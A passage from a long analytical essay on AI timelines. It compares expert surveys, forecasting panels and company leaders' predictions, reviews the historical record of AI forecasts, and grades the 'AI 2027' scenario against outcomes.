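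| Tadepalli | The same, with fixed chips and staff | 49% of simulations |
| Davidson, for Forethought | 100,000-fold gain in effective compute in under a year, without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity after AI automates all software research and 5% of other work | Within six years, in a simple simulation |
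| Byrnes | Brain-like AI goes from its first impressive results to superintelligence | 0–2 years |

Forethought considers a self-sustaining acceleration about as likely as not, but Davidson gives a lower chance to one fast enough to produce a 100,000-fold gain within a year. He published his range in 2025, before the recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so a somewhat higher figure would now be reasonable. The evidence on r and ρ is still too weak to justify near-certainty.

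## What expert surveys say and how much weight they can bear

Since 2012, surveys of AI experts have given median dates between 2040 and 2061 for human-level AI, while the heads of leading AI companies now expect it within a few years. Differences in definitions and question wording explain some of this gap. The rest is harder to judge, because the people who know most about unreleased AI systems also profit most if others believe in an early date.

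### The main surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They sent it to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

AI Impacts, a research group, later ran three nearly identical surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues describe those from 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of researchers with similar questions.

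For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute sends questions every month to the same group of scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
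| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 researchers | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 researchers | 20% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 researchers | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
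| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 researchers | – | AGI from scaling up current methods | No date; 76% thought it unlikely |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | – | AGI, for non-physical work only | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The oldest survey has the earliest date partly because its definition is the easiest to meet and partly because of who answered it. People from the AGI conferences, who thought the field should aim directly at general intelligence, supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors. In the AGI group, 46 percent also listed whole brain emulation among the most promising approaches, while none of the most cited authors did.

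The 2025 figure comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 percent of its respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This does not necessarily imply long timelines, though it is often read that way, because a researcher can believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect someone to find it within five years. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, as the argument over Cotra's forecast showed.

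In a newer survey on policy, more than half of the AI researchers who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, Sandle reported in November (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). People can hold that view whether they expect AGI in two years or in twenty.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, at 18,459 working addresses. It offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The 2,778 respondents each saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL).

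Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For FAOL, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL.

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, although AI went from clumsy translation to writing fluent prose. It then moved 13 years in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have changed their minds when progress became obvious, which suggests that they had not been following the trend closely enough to predict it.

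People often cite the 2047 median as evidence against strong AI by 2036, but the same forecast gives it a substantial chance. If the 40 points between 2027 and 2047 are spread evenly, the forecast rises by 2 points a year, so the chance of HLMI by the end of 2036 is

10 + 9 × 2 = 28 percent.

Strong AI is easier to achieve than HLMI, so respondents who were consistent would have given it a higher chance.

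### Why similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

HLMI and FAOL are nearly identical events, and Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for them are so far apart, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked only about "every task". Each person saw only one of the questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

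Averaging the forecasts makes the gap look larger. The two 10 percent dates are only ten years apart, but the gap widens at higher probabilities, depending on how many people give very distant dates or write "never". If 20 percent of respondents think an event will not happen for centuries, the average forecast reaches 50 percent when the other 80 percent are, on average, 62.5 percent sure that it has happened (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the doubters make up 45 percent, the others must be 91 percent sure (0.55 × 0.91 = 0.5), which may make the published date many decades later.

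The answers about AI research raise the most doubt about using these surveys to judge the newer argument for short timelines. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task within 45 years. But those who had studied in Europe expected it to take 80 years to automate the job of AI researcher, while those who had studied in Asia expected 109 and those who had studied in North America expected 124. These forecasts contradict each other, since AI research consists of tasks. In 2023, respondents asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated chose jobs in computing and mathematics more often than in any other category. AI has since improved fastest in those fields. Experts may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate because they know its difficulties best.

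### How the wording and the choice of people change the date

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and the other half for the probability that HLMI would arrive within a given time, such as 20 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions. But in the 2023 survey, the median date was 2040 (17 years away) among respondents asked for years and 2057 (34 years away) among those asked for probabilities. The widely reported date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

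About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is a mistake because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. AI Impacts removed these answers. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Most answers are therefore quick guesses by people who are experts in a particular part of AI research, not in predicting when HLMI will arrive.

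Forecasts also varied with where respondents took their first degree. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group still expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference in either survey. If knowing more about AI helped people predict the date, the most accomplished researchers would probably give different forecasts from the rest.

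The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 percent, so its sample could also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations, and it found no sign of a strong bias. But the share of people working in industry was only 61 percent as high among those who replied as among those who did not. The survey therefore underrepresents the staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

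Self-selection is stronger on public forecasting sites, where people choose whether to take part and which questions to answer. Between 2023 and 2025, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, the best-known site, moved from 2039 to 2031. Its users probably follow AI more closely than the average conference author, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to find the question worth answering.

A large sample does not solve these problems. Averaging 2,778 guesses removes most of the error that differs from person to person, but not errors that respondents share, such as a habit of underestimating exponential growth.

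### LEAP in the spring of 2026

LEAP asked about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is close to strong AI as defined here, and easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people.

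The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

Reports of the 2050 date tend to omit the condition. Without it, the experts' answers imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20 percent chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

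That is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet and its panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The choice of experts may be one reason. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists only 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry among its 277 experts. The other 157 were economists or staff of policy think tanks.

The wording may also have affected the forecasts. Strictly, panelists had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and experts could argue about that for years after a system met the definition. A footnote also describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

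The institute had already misreported the answers to a similar question. In its first wave, LEAP asked what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23 percent of her colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would give the same answer. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

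The spring forecasts also came before most of the evidence that has changed other forecasters' views this year. METR had not yet published its assessment of Anthropic or its estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved. LEAP's next wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, dealt mainly with catastrophes and other harms. The 2050 date therefore reflects expert opinion before the autumn, and the panel might well give an earlier date today.

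### From human-level AI to an explosion

Several surveys asked people to assume that HLMI exists and to estimate what would follow.

| Survey | What follows | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | The same | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
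| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, all three surveys | Technology improves dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |

Most experts expect AI to go far beyond the human level eventually, but few expect it to do so quickly. Opinions differ widely. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 299 people assessed the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

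These answers allow a rough estimate of the chance of explosive progress by the end of 2036. If such progress takes two years to follow HLMI, HLMI has to arrive by the end of 2034, which has a probability of about 24 percent in the 2023 forecast. Multiplying that by the 20 percent in the last row of the table gives about 5 percent. If HLMI arrived earlier, explosive progress would have more than two years to follow, which might raise the total to 7 or 8 percent.

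But the question is a poor test of the newer argument. HLMI includes AI research, so machines will have automated AI research by the time HLMI exists, and possibly years earlier. If automated research can start an explosion, it could do so before HLMI exists, and the explosion could then produce HLMI. A question about the two years after HLMI would not cover that explosion.

Another LEAP question avoids this problem because it specifies a year. Panelists rated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans, which Vinge compared to the singularity, is level 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. These figures are similar to the estimate from the 2023 survey, though 2040 is four years after the ten-year period ends in 2036.

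Nobody can check these forecasts yet. The median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years stayed at 10 percent from 2012 to 2023, even though the field changed greatly. Respondents may have been expressing a general sense that such things are unlikely. Estimates of research returns and computing limits from economists and others are also uncertain, but they are more useful because readers can see what they depend on.

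### How the forecasts have turned out

The experts also forecast when AI would reach much narrower milestones, and some of those dates have passed. The table compares the median forecasts from 2016 with what happened.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by late 2026 |
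| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 |

The respondents' forecasts were several years too late for programming and essays and 25 years too late for the Putnam, but too early for laundry. No single correction would fix all these errors. Halving every forecast wait, for example, would improve the Putnam forecast but make the laundry forecast worse.

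Respondents to the 2022 survey still expected AI to need years before it could write the history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

In 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six they expected later included writing a publishable machine-learning paper, proving theorems fit for a top journal, and solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, but they gave AI only a 60 percent chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium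 Prize problem by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Another of the six tasks was wiring a new house, which robots still can't do.

Skilled forecasters also made such mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July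 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

One surprise to which forecasters gave an 8.6 percent chance proves little, but the surprises kept going in the same direction. In the spring of 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80 percent success rate, and LEAP asked what the longest time horizon at that success rate would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

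Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to early 2025, but progress had since become faster. The experts' longer forecast implied even slower progress. At a seven-month doubling time, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would become 8 hours by September 2027, yet the experts' median date for 8 hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The experts apparently expected the trend to slow sharply, though there was no sign that it was doing so.

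Todd, who is also a member of the LEAP panel, notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Their forecasts have been least accurate on what AI can do at a computer, and more accurate, or even too optimistic, on robots and practical effects. HLMI requires physical skill, so the two kinds of error could partly cancel out in the dates experts give for it. Strong AI, however, consists of intellectual tasks, for which the experts' dates have mostly been too late.

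### Company leaders and independent researchers

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found early in 2026 that leaders of the most advanced laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. In October the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. His definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg reported in November, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg sees a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By comparison, LEAP's experts gave a 20 percent chance that their version of AGI would arrive by 2039.

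AI leaders' past forecasts look poor if one counts only hits and misses. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known public predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and the forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025. A third miss dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

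Counting misses also treats a forecast that came true a year late the same as one that was completely wrong. Many companies have now roughly reached the point Amodei described. Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the last 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts were too pessimistic, and superforecasters and the public were even more pessimistic. He suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

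If the same correction applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035. But errors in forecasting next year's coding tools may be a poor guide to errors in forecasting AGI. Todd's test also favours bold forecasters because it covers a period of unusually fast progress. Cautious forecasters would do better in a test that began with Hinton's remark about radiologists.

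Company leaders have a commercial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon, because an early date helps them raise money, hire staff and win the attention of governments. That is a reason to discount what they say, but it cannot fully explain their forecasts. Around 2000, a decade before DeepMind was founded, Legg was already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. Many others at these companies probably also expected AGI soon before they joined, since people who expect it soon have more reason to join than people who think it is a century away. Their agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence, much like that of the people at the AGI conferences in 2012.

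The inside knowledge of people at AI companies deserves more weight. They see models months before the public does, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on unreleased models, changed the minds of several independent forecasters. Most survey respondents work at universities and judge from published results.

Independent researchers with a long-standing interest in the question have no product to sell, but they have made the same mistakes as the panels. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve, and they compared forecasts for the mathematical olympiad. Christiano gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, almost the same as the tournament's experts, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In an interview with Patel the following year, Christiano gave a 15 percent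 chance by 2030, and 40 percent by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Building one would require technology far beyond today's, so his forecast is closer to one of the singularity than of strong AI. His estimate is also much higher than the chance LEAP's experts gave in 2026 to a change as large as the rise of humans.

Company leaders probably deserve more weight than the surveys on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, because they have seen the evidence and their recent record is better. Their advantage shrinks over ten years, since nobody has yet seen the models that would settle the question. The surveys are most useful as a lower bound on the probability of strong AI. Most of the researchers surveyed had given the subject little thought, and they went on to underestimate AI at intellectual work, but they still gave about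 a 28 percent chance by 2036 to an event harder than strong AI. The evidence since 2023 seems to give little reason to lower that figure.

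## What the record of past AI forecasts shows

Since the 1950s, well-known researchers have predicted human-level machines within a few decades, and every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong. Anyone who takes the outside view will therefore start by doubting a forecast of strong AI by 2036. But people often repeat the old predictions without checking them, and several were more hedged or less typical of their time than their reputation suggests.

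### The famous failures

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original wording of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. These are the best known, together with Vinge's:

| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | In twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not yet |
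| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | 1990s | Did not happen |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | In three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1978 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2030 | Still open |

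Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped write a program that proved mathematical theorems. In a 1957 speech, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon presented their forecasts for the next ten years. They expected a computer to win the world chess title, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

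Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had vastly more computing power than any machine of Simon's day. A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, but people had posed the problem. Proofs that anyone would consider important came in 2026, 59 years after the deadline. As Todd notes, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, in September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

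The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." In a published reply, Simon and Newell (1958) took Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. When a philosopher asked Simon forty years later for the source of the chess prediction, he replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon was right that computers would eventually play chess better than anyone, but his date was thirty years too early.

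Writers usually date Simon's remark about "any work" to a book of 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. This reading is too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. The passage softens Simon's forecast of what jobs would look like in 1980, but the technical claim was still wrong.

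Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion in science that would follow. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date was now about 15 years later than it had been 11 years before, so he expected a longer wait than he had in 1959.

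The most extreme quotation is also the least reliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Nobody can be sure what Minsky believed in 1970, so the quotation should not count as evidence either way, but his 1967 forecast is genuine and it failed.

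Vinge's forecast has not failed yet. He wrote in the abstract of his essay that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", and the *Vernor Vinge* page of Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, marks the forecast as wrong from 2023. But the essay itself gives a range of 2005 to 2030, which Vinge added because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, repeated that range and stood by it.

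### How typical the famous forecasters were

Muehlhauser puts the peak of enthusiasm for AI between 1956 and 1973. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, aiming to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

Investment in AI rose again in the early 1980s, but mostly for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The first commercial success helped a computer manufacturer configure customers' orders and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against raising expectations as their predecessors had. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied contains only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two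 of them by Moravec. The field has therefore not promised strong AI continuously for seventy years, contrary to the common view. A few prominent people made most of the famous promises, over about fifteen years.

Their colleagues were more cautious. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Twenty-seven percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent after more than 50 years. The median respondent therefore expected human-level AI by 2022, and only those who expected it after more than 50 years could still be right.

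*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known statistical study of AI forecasts. It used 257 published statements about the future of AI that contractors had collected for the organisation now called MIRI. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast. A date that near can interest an audience, but few people will remember the forecast when the date comes.

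Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like other people's. This finding was a mistake, though writers still repeat it. Katja Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), for AI Impacts, that the pair had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the forecast, not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

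AI Impacts corrected and reanalysed the collection. People working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. People who published forecasts also gave earlier dates than similar people gave in surveys, probably because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it. The few forecasts made before 1980 put AI fewer years away than later ones did, but the typical wait was about the same in forecasts made before and after 2000.

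The collection is a poor basis for general rules. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts and found that 71 percent came from three sources: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The interviews also cannot add much to a record of failure, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Someone who said in 2011 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting it would arrive between 2026 and 2036.

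Another suspicion is that people predict the singularity will come soon enough for them to benefit from it. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers tended to expect this around when they turned 70. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and the writer Kevin Kelly named the "Maes-Garreau law" after them. Minsky fits it well. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

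If the law held in general, young forecasters would predict much longer waits than old ones. A 30-year-old might expect the singularity in 45 years and a 65-year-old in 15. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no tendency for dates to fall just before the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (about −0.02) between age and predicted wait. Wishful thinking may still affect forecasts in other ways.

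### Forecasts that were too slow or have held up

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made more careful forecasts than Simon, and they proved more accurate. In 1961 he suggested that a machine for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new design, whose components worked together in large groups, with no simple job for any single one. This fairly describes a modern neural network. Two years later he called research on simulated networks of neurons important in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from it for ten or twenty years without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Neural networks took about fifty years to dominate AI. Shannon also gave no date for human-level AI, which made him less likely than Simon to be proved wrong.

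In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider correctly expected a period in which people and computers would think together before machines could do much thinking alone. He expected people to set the goals and judge the results. An Air Force study group had estimated that this period would end in about 1980, which would leave 15 years to use the partnership, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Vinge also correctly expected machines to need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, because developing the software would involve many false starts.

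Among people who gave a date, Shane Legg has the most impressive record so far. In 2011, in the interview series that Muehlhauser describes, Legg gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Most AI researchers did not take such dates seriously at the time. Legg had already held roughly this view for about ten years, and he repeated the 2028 median in 2023. His current estimate, a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, is only slightly more optimistic.

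Unlike Good's forecast, Legg's has kept to a date that gets closer as the years pass, from 17 years away in 2011 to about two now. But nobody can say yet whether it is correct. When many people make forecasts, some are bound to look good for a while, and people remember those. Legg's record deserves some weight because he gave probabilities and stuck to them in public, although we cannot tell from one date whether he had insight or luck.

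Recent forecasts of what AI can do have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, as the surveys also show. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd says he was wrong partly because he assumed that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace. He also expected scores to rise by the same number of points in each period, but early scores tend to rise by the same ratio. If a model's score goes from 2 to 4 percent in some period, a score of 10 percent will probably go to 20 in a similar period, not 12.

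Todd had also given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Some recent errors went the other way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the forecasters it reviewed expected the best model to fix 88 percent of the software bugs in a standard test by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a group should learn much from the benchmark misses.

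### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusual because its authors have been checking it publicly before the period it covers has ended. The scenario came out in April 2025 and runs from clumsy AI assistants that summer to superintelligence at the end of 2027. When it was published, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. One of his co-authors wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". Its authors therefore thought events would probably move more slowly than the scenario.

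In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction for 2025 with what happened. In February they estimated that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

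| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI or its equivalent worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd and the others from the February grading. One grade there depended heavily on a technicality, because the original graph showed the wrong predicted curve for time horizons. Actual progress was 66 percent of the predicted pace when measured against that curve, and 104 percent when measured against the intended one.

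To turn a pace into a date, one stretches the scenario's calendar. Coding becomes fully automated in *AI 2027* around January 2027, which is 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace this takes

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which leads to December 2027. At 75 percent it takes 28 months, which leads to August 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario reaches after about 33 months, would come in the middle of 2029 at the slower pace and at the end of 2028 at the faster one. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to fall, because computing power and staff could not keep growing so fast, and for that reason put the slower pace's dates about a year later.

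The scenario's least accurate predictions were about people. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and commits national resources to them in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project concedes does not seem to have happened. The least accurate numerical prediction was for the American public's attention to AI, at least as measured by the survey the project had chosen.

A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario depends on uplift from AI, which the authors estimated was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. The reply was that revenue, a measure of real-world usefulness, had exceeded the prediction. Part of the shortfall also arose because the authors had lowered their starting estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

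In November this weakness seemed to disappear. According to Lifland and colleagues, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI is now speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. This measure was far behind the scenario in February and ahead of it in November, so it is not a steady guide to the future. Better evidence may explain the change as much as faster progress does.

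### How the authors changed their minds

Newspapers have misreported the authors' forecasts. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date, and other papers reprinted or followed the story, including the Irish Examiner in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project identified two main errors. Reporters had compared the year Kokotajlo once thought most likely with a newer figure of a different kind, and they had attributed the newer figure to him when it came from a website that displayed Lifland's assumptions.

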